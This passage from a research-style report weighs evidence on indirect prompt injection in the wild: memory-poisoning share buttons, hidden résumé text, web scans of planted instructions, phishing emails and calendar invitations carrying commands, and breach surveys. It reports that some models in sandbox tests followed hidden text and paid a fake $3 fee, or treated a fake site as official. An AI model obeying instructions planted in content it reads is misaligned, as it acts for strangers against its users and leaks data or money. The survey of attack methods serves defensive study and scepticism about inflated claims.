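The marketer Metehan Yesilyurt promoted the buttons in June 2025 in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025). Google was sending websites fewer visitors, and Yesilyurt hoped assistants could replace some of them. Yesilyurt called the method "SEO for AI memory", after search engine optimisation, the practice of getting websites to the top of search results. The article came with a free link generator and a free plugin for websites.

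Yesilyurt wrote that the method was working and showed screenshots of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. The visits aren't good evidence that the assistants remembered anything, because some readers who click a button for a ChatGPT summary will return through the links in it, even if ChatGPT saves nothing to memory.

According to the article, nobody was using the buttons yet. Microsoft published its findings on 31 companies just over seven months later. Severi had expected attackers to take "much, much more time" to exploit assistants' memories.

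Few of the people using these techniques seem to think they are attacking anything. Fame Razak, a technology consultant who hid a line of praise in a résumé, told the New York Times that if agencies could use AI to screen applicants, "surely it's OK for me". Leaming wouldn't call the applicants malicious. The main objection to the buttons is the lack of disclosure. According to an article in Search Engine Journal, nothing in the link tells users it will write to their assistant's memory. The journal's *Microsoft: ‘Summarize With AI’ Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations* adds that it is unclear whether AI companies will penalise the practice.

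Planting hidden text also takes almost no effort. Applicants learn the trick from TikTok or ask ChatGPT for the wording, and a company can install a plugin to do it. Zhang and colleagues found only ordinary readable text, often combining several well-known phrasings, and none of the mathematically optimised attacks that academics study. People evidently plant such text without knowing whether it works, so a large number of attempts isn't evidence of a high success rate.

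The main risk for people who hide text is getting caught. Natalie Park, a recruiter at the software company Commercetools, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the applicants. They are easy to catch because the text is in a file they sent the employer under their own names. Likewise, a company that wants an assistant to recommend it has to name itself in the request. Searching for hidden text is also cheap. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of running their main detector on all the résumés at about $20.

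A data thief, unlike a job applicant, wouldn't need to give a name. The thief could also use each message only once and tell the assistant not to mention it, as Aim's researchers did with EchoLeak. A scan that finds thousands of careless applicants could therefore miss such a thief.

Stealing data would also be harder than influencing a score or a recommendation. An applicant only needs the screener to produce a better score, and a marketer only needs the assistant to mention a product. A data thief needs an assistant with access to private information and, as Willison pointed out about EchoLeak, some way to send it out. Even proof that hidden commands often worked on résumé screeners wouldn't show that anyone could use them to steal payroll data.

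Kochavi's search comes closest to evidence about more dangerous attacks, because it began as a hunt for malicious links. Neither Microsoft's post nor the podcast mentions finding one. That is mildly reassuring, but Microsoft doesn't say there were none, and links in emails are only one way to reach an assistant.

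## Hidden instructions on the open web and tools sold to plant them

An agent that compares suppliers or looks up technical documentation reads web pages written by strangers, any of which could contain instructions for it. In 2026, several research teams searched the public web for such instructions and found thousands, mostly from website owners trying to annoy or deter the bots that copy their pages. A few were meant to make agents pay money or reveal secrets. None of the teams reported a company's agent following any of the instructions they found. Security companies also found instructions for AI systems in phishing emails, and advertisements on criminal forums for tools that write such instructions.

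### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

The most thorough count is by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and processed about half of its October 2025 edition. That gave them 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is roughly a website.)

Running a language model over so many pages would have cost too much, so the team searched for phrases. They collected known wordings of prompt injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and swapped in synonyms until they had 3,963 phrases. These produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl.

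Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases, so two reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected examples from the groups and kept only text that functioned as an instruction to an AI system. They excluded more than half of the Common Crawl matches. The remaining 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages (about one in 124,000) and 285 hosts (about 0.001%).

The team also used Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers by scanning internet addresses, which raised the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. But the team searched both only for pages that contained the phrases, so the extra results can't show how common injections are. Dividing 2,042 by the 24.8 million hosts in Common Crawl would give a rate seven times too high.

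The true number of injections is certainly higher than Khodayari and colleagues counted, so they present their figures as a lower bound. Their phrase search misses unusual wordings, most other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl also has few pages that require a login, and a malicious site could show its instructions only to AI agents.

The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of the pages, and about two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection.

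### Most of the text comes from site owners

Website operators placed 80.6% of the injections found in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that third parties supply to a site, such as job advertisements and product listings. Only 1.8%, or 220 injections, were in comments and other user posts. An outsider who wanted to attack visitors' agents through a trusted website would have to use one of the last two routes or break into the site.

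The team sorted the injections from all three sources by purpose. Some have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| What the text tries to do | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make bots reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
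| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

The paper classes disruption as "offensive" and protecting material as "defensive", but its host counts imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had text of both kinds. Many of the hosts' owners were probably using nonsense in retaliation for bots copying their pages. One text tells the model to return random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains an AI on the site gives up all their intellectual property.

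People evidently copy these texts from one another, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common, a demand for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, or half of the total. On almost as many hosts, 1,017, the text is in a header named "X-LLM", a line of information that the server sends with a page but browsers don't display. One operator or one piece of software may therefore be responsible for half of the hosts in the study.

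About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. This is not necessarily a sign of malice, because just over half were in headers, a natural place to leave a message for a machine.

Only 13 texts were meant to obtain secrets, nine of them the model's standing instructions and four of them things like passwords and keys. The examples in the paper don't look like professional work. One is an instruction to email the model's prompt data to an address, along with a limerick about cheese. Another 157 texts, which the paper counts under disruption, contained commands to do things like delete a database.

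### What models did with the text

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models would follow real injections. They took one page containing each of 100 different injection texts and had 13 models summarise the pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They checked every answer by hand.

The models followed the injected text in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The format made a large difference:

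| Format of the page | Trials in which the model obeyed | Trials that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's underlying code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that part of it was hidden, so the hidden instruction looks like ordinary writing. In this format, the three smallest models followed the instruction in 8% of trials, compared with between 2.4% and 3.4% for the other groups of models.

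The low rates for HTML and full responses are partly misleading because many of those pages were too long for the model, and a failure to answer isn't evidence of resistance. The snapshot is better evidence that keeping the page's structure helps, because it caused few errors and still had a rate of only 1.1%.

In six trials, a model flagged the malicious instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

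At the rates in this study, an agent that opened pages at random would come across an injection on one page in 124,000 and obey about one in 64 of those, or about one in eight million pages. The usual result would be a spoiled summary. This is only a rough illustration, because agents don't choose pages at random and a scammer can try to get a page to the top of the search results. The models in the trials also had no tools, so the team could see whether the text changed an answer but not whether it would have led to a payment or a leak.

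### Google's scan and the 32% rise

Google published a similar study, *AI threats in the wild*, in April 2026. It also searched Common Crawl for familiar phrases, but then used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match before people reviewed the results. As in the other study, most of the initial matches were harmless, often educational material about prompt injection.

Google sorted most of what remained into six groups:

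- pranks, such as telling the AI to change its tone;
- guidance that would help readers, such as context to add to a summary;
- self-promotion;
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading;
- attempts to steal data;
- attempts to destroy files.

Google found only a few attempts at theft and judged them unsophisticated. The example it gave came from a website author who was apparently running an experiment. Google also gave an example of a command to delete files, which it considered unlikely to work.

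Google's most quoted result is a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Khodayari and colleagues found 170 texts written to obtain secrets or issue destructive commands. If Google's malicious category was about that large, a 32% rise would be about 54 more cases. Google also doesn't say whether it counted texts, pages or websites. If it counted pages, one line added to every page of a single site could have caused much of the increase. The scan is worth repeating because this figure doesn't establish a trend.

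In 2025, researchers published prompts for stealing data, but Google didn't find significant numbers of attacks that used them. It concluded that attackers were not yet using this research at scale. This finding covers only the archived public web, which wouldn't contain an email like the one in EchoLeak.

### Pages that ask agents for money

In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, described twelve examples of hidden instructions on web pages, along with a more elaborate page it had first reported in December 2025. That page was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and made-up comments. The page contained hidden instructions for AI systems that check advertisements, telling them to approve it. It made 24 separate attempts, using methods that included transparent text, several languages and lookalike letters from other alphabets.

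Whoever made this page had an obvious motive and put in considerable effort, unlike most of the people who wrote the texts found in the two scans. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a live ad-checking system. Only a company whose system had checked the page could say whether the system was fooled.

The twelve other examples range from a fake betting site that calls itself the official one to a personal blog that asks for the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 rates each by what its author wanted, because defenders can seldom see which texts succeed. A hidden line telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as "critical" even if no AI with a database ever visits the site. Unit 42 also reports that 14.2% of its detections tried to destroy data, but not how many detections there were. (Its article opens with a directive telling AI agents not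 to follow the examples, which is a reminder that instructions to machines can be harmless.)

In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described pages found by the security company Forcepoint. One, which tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, was already on Unit 42's list. Two others ask for a poem about corn and for the word "cows". A fourth asks for a secret key but also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so the page may be part of a puzzle.

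Sewani writes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but doesn't identify any agent that took such an action. Sewani also suggests that templates shared between sites are a sign of organised tools. That is possible, but the people who demand random numbers from bots also share templates, and they could be copying a joke.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026 by Zscaler, another security company, has the strongest evidence of an organised attempt to take money from agents. Zscaler found a website posing as documentation for a piece of Python code. Its operator had filled it with search terms so that coding agents would find it. Hidden text told the agents they could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence by card or in cryptocurrency. The same operator had ten projects on GitHub that linked to similar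 sites, which used pretexts such as restaurant bookings and visa applications. One of the sites, a running blog, was among Unit 42's twelve examples.

To test the page, Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then ran it with 26 models in a sandbox where no real money could move. Four models (15%) paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That rate is about ten times the one in the summary trials. The tests are too different to compare closely, but it makes sense that a plausible $3 fee would work better on an agent with a payment tool than a demand for random numbers would on a model writing a summary.

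Zscaler did not observe a payment by any agent other than its own. The operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, possibly from earlier scams. An agent could still have paid by card through Stripe, since those payments don't appear in public records. Even a wallet payment of the right amount wouldn't have shown that an agent paid, because the site showed the same offer to human developers. Zscaler's conclusion that its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact" is therefore premature.

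Zscaler's second find was a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site instructed models to treat it as the official one. No model did so when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 treated the fake as official when given it alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it was the only page provided.

| Report | What it found | Live system seen reading or obeying the text | Sells security products |
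|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 injections | None, only offline tests | No |
| Google | Six kinds of text, number unpublished | None | Yes |
| Unit 42 | Twelve examples and the ad-review scam | None | Yes |
| Sewani (Forcepoint) | Ten examples | None identified | Yes |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns | None, only its own agent | Yes |

All of these finds are planted instructions, which are level 2 on the scale. Many must have reached a model, since AI companies' crawlers and search tools visit huge numbers of pages, but none of the five reports documents this happening.

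Some website owners may have better evidence of which systems follow instructions on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 texts that work as traps, for example by telling an agent to contact a particular address. If an agent obeyed, the owner of that address would have a record of the visit. The study did not include such records.

### How planted text became "hijacked" agents

Google described the hidden instructions it found as pranks, experiments and a few crude attempts at theft. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered both the Google and Forcepoint reports, noted that neither team had found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Some writers have nevertheless described these finds as successful attacks. In May 2026, shortly after the two reports appeared, Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now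 a Real-World AI Security Threat* that, according to the researchers, the technique was "now being executed against production AI systems".

Coverage of Zscaler's report also overstated its findings. The headline of Paganini (2026), *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, is true only of the agent Zscaler built. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns and classes the harm as "realized, not just potential". Zscaler documented no such losses. The monitor had made the same mistake with SearchLeak.

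Security companies' marketing can be just as misleading. A Forcepoint page calls the ten texts that Sewani found "working attacks", although the company showed only that they were on live websites. The headline of another Forcepoint article, Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, could be read as reporting a serious incident at a real company, but the article describes a laboratory test on one email summariser with no safeguards.

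KnowBe4's *Prompt Injection and the Rise of Agentic Risk* claims that prompt injection is happening "against real enterprise systems, with real consequences". KnowBe4 sells email security and a product for managing the risks of agents. The claim has some basis, since an outsider very probably manipulated Cline's agent. But Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) gives a different impression. Darktrace also sells security products, and it writes that the technique has only a handful of confirmed victims so far.

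Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler have a commercial interest in reporting these pages, but other people could visit the pages they listed, and some sites appear on more than one list. The companies' descriptions of what the pages achieved deserve more suspicion.

### Instructions in phishing emails

Email matters more than the web for assistants like Copilot, since an attacker can send a message to a chosen employee. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025) describes malicious prompts that its analysts found in harmless-looking emails.

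The phishing email that Barracuda described in October 2026 contained hidden instructions that could make an assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent, so that the employee would open it. According to Mascellino, the email looked like internal correspondence, with the same address for sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain that helped it pass reputation-based filters. It also had a password-protected attachment, which ordinary email security has trouble inspecting.

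This plan is more modest than EchoLeak. The assistant doesn't need to find secrets or send anything out, because the damage would come from the employee's mistake. The attacker also loses little if the instructions fail, since the email still works as ordinary phishing. The hidden text is therefore only weak evidence that the sender expected it to work.

Other scammers hide text in phishing emails to try to make AI filters classify the messages as safe, according to a Sublime Security analysis covered in Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*. These filters are also AI systems that businesses use, but fooling one only gets the message delivered. It doesn't give the attacker control of an assistant that can read company files.

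A reliable count of emails containing prompt injections is hard to find. The largest number in circulation measures "text salting", which means hiding a lot of harmless text in an email to confuse the filter. In July 2026, Barracuda reported more than a million phishing attacks with such hidden text, according to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026). Spammers used this technique long before language models. Like the hidden keywords in résumés, the text isn't an instruction, so the figure isn't a count of prompt injections.

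Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, also from July 2026, gives a better idea of the scale, although it doesn't give a number. The large email security company had not yet seen hidden instructions in email used regularly or on a large scale. This finding deserves some weight because Proofpoint examines a great deal of email and would benefit from announcing a wave of attacks. It could still have missed a small number of carefully worded messages.

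### Tools for sale

Proofpoint's main news was that people on closed criminal forums were selling tools to write prompt injections. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month, and the tools generated four kinds of material:

- Emails with instructions in white text on a white background, as in the example of the accounts clerk.
- PDF files that look like ordinary confidentiality agreements. One contained an instruction to email all spreadsheets to an outside address.
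- Calendar invitations with instructions in the meeting description.
- Web pages and advertisements with instructions in places that people don't normally see, such as the text description of an image.

The calendar invitation is probably the most worrying. In Proofpoint's example, the meeting appears in the victim's calendar even if the victim doesn't accept it. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings would then read the instructions to upload data to the attacker and delete the prompt afterwards. GeminiJack could also begin with a calendar invitation, so criminals were advertising something similar about seven months after researchers published it. But an invitation generator doesn't provide a way to get the data out.

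Proofpoint doesn't report that any of the tools worked against a company's assistant, or that any buyer used one on a victim. It calls the techniques "still experimental" and thinks it "debatable" whether an agent would process the instruction in the PDF as intended, because of where the text sits in the file. No antivirus product on the scanning site VirusTotal flagged that PDF, which shows that the file could get past scanners but not that an assistant would follow its instruction. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) quotes Proofpoint's Yaniv Miron as attributing the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection to research and speculation rather than attacks in the wild.

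The email tool's price isn't evidence of quality either. Job applicants hide instructions in white text for free, so subscribers are presumably paying for convenience or for wording the seller claims is effective. Proofpoint gives no sales figures or success rates.

Sophos' *AI in the underground* gives reasons to be cautious about criminals' advertisements. It covers forum posts from the first months of 2026, and Sophos did not validate the sellers' claims. One post about a tool for disguising malware used almost the same words as a public post on X from the day before. Another promoted a security testing assistant that anyone could download free from GitHub. A seller of prompt injection tools could likewise be repackaging researchers' published examples.

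Most of the people Sophos describes wanted to use AI rather than attack other people's AI systems. They sold access to ChatGPT and Claude, exchanged ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and advertised for prompt engineers. Others doubted that AI was much use to them. Sophos describes no tool for planting instructions in a company's email or documents. It reported only a selection of examples, so the absence of such tools doesn't contradict Proofpoint, but it suggests that they were not yet prominent in the market in early 2026.

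Proofpoint's samples could help establish whether anyone uses the tools. If a generator tends to produce recognisable wording or formatting, email security companies can search for it in the messages they scan. A match in a real company's mail would show that the tools were in use, but investigators would need the assistant's own records to confirm that an attack had worked.

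## What incident responders, breach surveys and incident databases record

The attacks on Drift, Nx and Cline became known one at a time, because a victim or a researcher published something. Annual reports by incident responders, surveys of breached companies and public incident databases cover far more incidents, but most of them could miss a wave of attacks on business assistants. They have no category for an attack in which text misled a company's assistant, so such an attack would be recorded under another name or not at all. The main exception is IBM's annual survey, in which some companies reported prompt injection, but without details that anyone could check.

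### Mandiant's investigations

Mandiant based *M-Trends 2026* on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, so its data covers organisations that knew or suspected they had an intruder and brought in investigators. For each intrusion, Mandiant tries to establish how the attacker first got in.

| First way in | Share of 2025 investigations where Mandiant could identify it |
|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 32% |
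| Voice phishing | 11% |
| Access gained earlier by another group | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% |
| Compromised or malicious website | 8% |
| Email phishing | 6% |
| Insider | 6% |
| Compromise of a third party | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

Mandiant names five routes that make up at least part of "other", including password guessing and SQL injection. Prompt injection is not among them.

If someone had used EchoLeak to steal from a company, Mandiant might have counted the theft in the first row, because it defines an exploit as the use of a flaw with a CVE number, and EchoLeak has one. The same attack on an assistant with no catalogued flaw would presumably have gone under "other". Mandiant's question also fits such attacks poorly, because an attacker who sends a poisoned email never has to enter the company's network.

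Mandiant's percentages leave out intrusions whose starting point it couldn't identify. Companies often keep logs for only 90 days, and Mandiant found that some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, by which time the evidence of how they got in was gone. A theft through an assistant could easily end up among these unexplained cases, or the company might not notice it.

The table suggests that misled assistants were the starting point for at most roughly 13% of the intrusions where that point is known, unless some were counted as exploits. That 13% also includes the five routes Mandiant names. If misled assistants had been as common as voice phishing, Mandiant would surely have given them their own row.

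M-Trends also has a page on AI, mostly about how attackers use it for researching targets, deception and writing malware. Google's threat intelligence team, which works with Mandiant, has described two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query a language model while they run, to avoid detection. It has also described "distillation attacks", which extract the workings of a valuable model. The victim is the company that owns the model, so a business that only uses an assistant wouldn't appear in that category.

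Two items on the page concern AI tools that a business uses. Mandiant saw attackers steal credentials for AI applications. It also investigated malware called QUIETVAULT, whose description matches the malware in the Nx attack. Prompt injection appears only as something Mandiant's testers try on clients with permission, which is level 1.

Mandiant said that 2025 was not the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI." The remark follows a passage about attackers' use of AI. Mandiant doesn't claim that nobody misled a company's assistant, though the remark could be quoted that way.

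The Drift thefts probably belong in the third-party row, which includes break-ins at cloud software suppliers. Mandiant lists UNC6395, the group behind the thefts, among the groups it encountered most often in the Americas in 2025.

### Verizon's much larger sample

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, publishes an annual Data Breach Investigations Report. The 2026 edition covers 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries, including 22,000 confirmed data breaches, according to Verdict. The data are from 2025, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

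Verizon's best-known findings about AI concern attackers' own use of AI and "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval, rather than attacks on AI assistants. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* reports that the AI section of Verizon's report draws on a study of 793 threat actors, which Verizon carried out with Anthropic. Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds* (2026) reports that shadow AI use has tripled and is now the third most common source of non-malicious data leaks. Such leaks, as when an employee pastes a customer list into an unapproved chatbot, involve no outside attacker.

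Healthcare Innovation's headline also makes it sound as if AI drove all the vulnerability exploitation that Verizon counted. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, making this the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years, but that figure covers exploited vulnerabilities in general.

Even for a familiar type of breach, the totals depend heavily on the definition. Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, while Mandiant traced only 5% of intrusions to a third party in the same year. The samples differ, but much of the gap is presumably because Verizon counts a supplier's involvement at any stage, while Mandiant counts only the initial point of entry. Such a large difference is good reason to be suspicious of any single figure for "AI breaches".

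### IBM's 13%

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out an annual survey of data breaches sponsored by IBM. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, it interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these organisations, 13% reported a security incident on an AI model or application that resulted in a breach, and another 8% weren't sure whether their breach had involved such an incident. Among the 13%, 97% said they had lacked proper access controls for AI.

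All 600 companies had suffered some kind of breach, and 13% of them, or about 78, had suffered a breach of their AI. The headline of the press release, IBM (2025), gives both percentages but refers simply to "organizations", so readers could easily conclude that the 13% applies to all companies.

The 97% is therefore about 76 organisations out of 78. It doesn't show that missing controls cause these breaches, because that would require a comparison with organisations whose AI had not been breached. The 2026 edition allows a rough comparison. Among organisations with an AI breach, 92% lacked proper access controls, while about 60% of all organisations did not report using access controls on AI models and data. The controls probably help, but the comparison is weak because few companies that have just had a breach would describe their controls as proper.

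IBM then broke down the incidents by type, and an organisation could report more than one type. The last column below is an estimate from IBM's percentages.

| Type of incident | Share of organisations with an AI breach | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, including compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins | 30% | 23 |
| Model inversion (working out a model's training data from its answers) | 24% | 19 |
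| Model evasion (inputs designed to make a model misjudge) | 21% | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) | 15% | 12 |

About 13 organisations, or 2% of the sample, therefore reported a breach involving prompt injection. The survey period ended in February 2025, before EchoLeak became public and before the attacks on Amazon Q, Nx and Cline. The number is surprising because, if all 13 answers were accurate, a sample of 600 organisations had more cases of harmful prompt injection than anyone has publicly confirmed since.

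There are good reasons to doubt that all these reports were accurate. More organisations reported model inversion than prompt injection, although inversion is a fairly technical attack and Pustozerova and colleagues found "relatively few documented operational incidents" of attacks on AI in general. Some of the people interviewed probably used these terms loosely. A manager whose chatbot had revealed a customer's details might call that inversion, prompt injection or both. IBM describes none of the 13 cases, so nobody can check what happened. The category also covers every kind of AI application, so it would include both a visitor typing commands into a public chatbot and an email carrying malicious instructions to an office assistant.

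The answers still deserve some weight. Companies may well tell a researcher things they would never announce, and 13 cases among 600 breached organisations isn't an implausible number. The survey could also have missed cases, because the breaches in it involved between 2,960 and 113,620 records. The theft of one contract from the accounts clerk's mailbox would have been too small for the sample.

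### Why an "AI breach" can be a stolen key

Supply chain, the largest category in IBM's table, can include incidents in which nobody misled a model. A company could truthfully choose it after someone used a stolen token to commit a theft, or after a badly written plug-in left the assistant's files open to anyone on the internet.

The Drift thefts happened during the period covered by the 2026 edition, so any Drift customer in that sample could have counted its loss as an AI breach, an ordinary supplier breach or both. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many AI-related breaches came from weaknesses in the breached companies' wider systems rather than from flaws in a particular model.

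IBM publishes separate figures for shadow AI and for attackers' use of AI. The next table compares the two editions. Some of the 2026 figures come from a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

| What IBM counted | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations, all with a data breach | 600 | 602 |
| Period of the breaches | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
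| Breach of an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Lacked proper AI access controls, among those | 97% | 92% |
| Incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Attackers used AI | 16% | About 25% |

In the 2026 edition, 21%, 25% and 43% could each be taken as the figure for "AI breaches", but only the 21% figure is mainly about attacks on a company's own approved AI. Attackers' use of AI is mostly deepfake impersonation, malware and phishing.

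The last row is hard to interpret because it is unclear which breaches IBM counted. In 2025, IBM reported that attackers had used AI in 16% of data breaches. In its 2026 press release, IBM (2026) gives the new figure as one in four *malicious* breaches and calls this a 56% increase. In the 2025 edition, malicious attacks caused only 51% of breaches, and human error and IT failures caused the rest. If that share was similar in 2026 and the release is worded correctly, attackers used AI in about 13% of all breaches, which would be a fall. Baker Donelson describes the same figure as a share of organisations. It is more likely that the release is worded loosely and the increase is real.

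The rise from 13% to 21% in breaches of AI models and applications is too large to be chance if the two samples are comparable. Part of the rise is probably because more companies had AI systems to attack by 2026. The list of causes also seems to have changed. Cloud misconfiguration (badly set-up rented computers or storage) wasn't among the five types in the 2025 edition, but in 2026 it tied with compromised APIs, apps and plug-ins as the most common cause, at 27%. About 34 organisations reported it, while the total reporting an AI breach grew by about 48. If many of those 34 wouldn't have counted their incident as an AI breach a year earlier, a broader idea of what counts as one could explain much of the increase.

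It is hard to tell whether prompt injection grew, because neither IBM's press release nor its article on the results gives the number of cases. IBM put the average cost of a breach involving prompt injection at $5.89 million, second only to model inversion at $6.07 million. If its share had stayed at 17%, that average would come from about 21 breaches, and one expensive case could change it a lot.

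The annual reports contain little evidence about 2026. Mandiant's and Verizon's data is from 2025, and IBM's ends in February 2026. If a wave of attacks began in the spring or summer of 2026, as use of Copilot grew, it would first appear in the 2027 editions.

### Databases of flaws and incidents

Public databases are updated more often, and anyone can search them. Their weakness is that most were built to answer some other question.

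CISA keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which US federal agencies have to fix by set dates. The list misses many attacks on AI assistants because, to be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it and a clear remedy for users to apply. When Microsoft fixes Copilot on its own servers, users have nothing to apply. Prompt injection often exploits no particular bug, so there may be nothing to assign a CVE number to. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, rounded up eight AI incidents from the first quarter of 2026. Only one had a CVE number, so the other seven could not have been on CISA's list.

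MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that runs the CVE system, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. It labels each case study as an incident or an exercise, a distinction that most lists leave out. The label is useful only if people who reuse the cases keep it. ATLAS covers far more than assistants. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 89 "real-world" attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. Convolutional neural networks, which mostly process images, were among the most frequent targets in that study.

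The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, such as a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest after a face recognition error. By March 2026 it had 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, so counting reports would overstate the number of incidents about fourfold. The database has optional fields for details such as the attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill them in inconsistently. A search for deliberate attacks on business assistants would therefore miss any whose contributor left the intent field blank.

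A smaller project, the AI Vulnerability Database, listed 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports on its website when Krawczyk and colleagues looked. They describe the reports as "concrete incidents", but their example involves a real fault and no attack. A model rated a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on which country it mentioned.

Pustozerova and colleagues chart incidents from the OECD's incident monitor, with separate lines for those involving agents, those with a CVE number and those with an AI security label. They describe the incidents with CVE numbers as intentional exploits of known vulnerabilities. But a CVE number shows only that somebody catalogued a flaw, and researchers find many flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. SearchLeak was one, though the monitor recorded it as harm. A rising line could therefore reflect more disclosures by researchers as well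 as more attacks, and the chart can't separate the two.

### The 7,714 "incidents" behind OWASP's list

OWASP also ranks the ten most important security risks in applications built on language models, and prompt injection is first in the August 2026 edition. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the expert opinion behind the list with what they call a record of real incidents. They belong to the OWASP group responsible for the list and describe their work as exploratory.

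The dataset contains 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had a usable label. Of these, 6,297 (95%) came from three databases of software vulnerabilities, and the other 342 came from a collection of AI harms and controversies. So nearly all the labelled "incidents" are descriptions of flaws, and the existence of a record doesn't show whether or how often attackers used the flaw.

Many of the records weren't about language models, because Lambros and Wilson had searched the vulnerability databases for AI-related keywords, which also matched software that merely mentioned machine learning. Three language models sorted the records into 20 kinds of risk, but 2,394, more than a third, fitted none of them. Sorting was difficult even for a person. One reviewer checked 1,200 records by hand and overruled the models' consensus on 553.

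About 29 practitioners had rated the risks for the list and ranked prompt injection first. In the ranking from the records, it came 12th, with a plausible range from 4th to 18th. Overall, the two rankings agreed only weakly. They scored 0.20 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the uncertainty range included 0.

Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low in the data because defences mostly hold, so the records contain only "the successes that got through". That would make sense if the data were a collection of attacks, but it consists almost entirely of flaws, so the low rank means that people have filed fewer records about prompt injection than about other risks. There may be few because, as with CISA's list, an attack that works on language models in general is hard to file as a bug in one version of one product. Neither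 prompt injection's 12th place in the data nor its first place in the vote is good evidence of how common attacks are.

OWASP's group gave the expert vote three-quarters of the weight in the final ranking and the data one quarter. Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote; the analysis of 7,714 incidents did not find it to be the leading threat.

Lambros and Wilson used the same method to classify 46 incidents involving AI agents, which another OWASP group had selected by hand. Only 26% of the labels matched. A small set of checked cases is probably a better starting point for counting attacks than thousands of keyword matches, but people disagreed about how to classify even these cases.

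### Thirty-six examples of "promptware"

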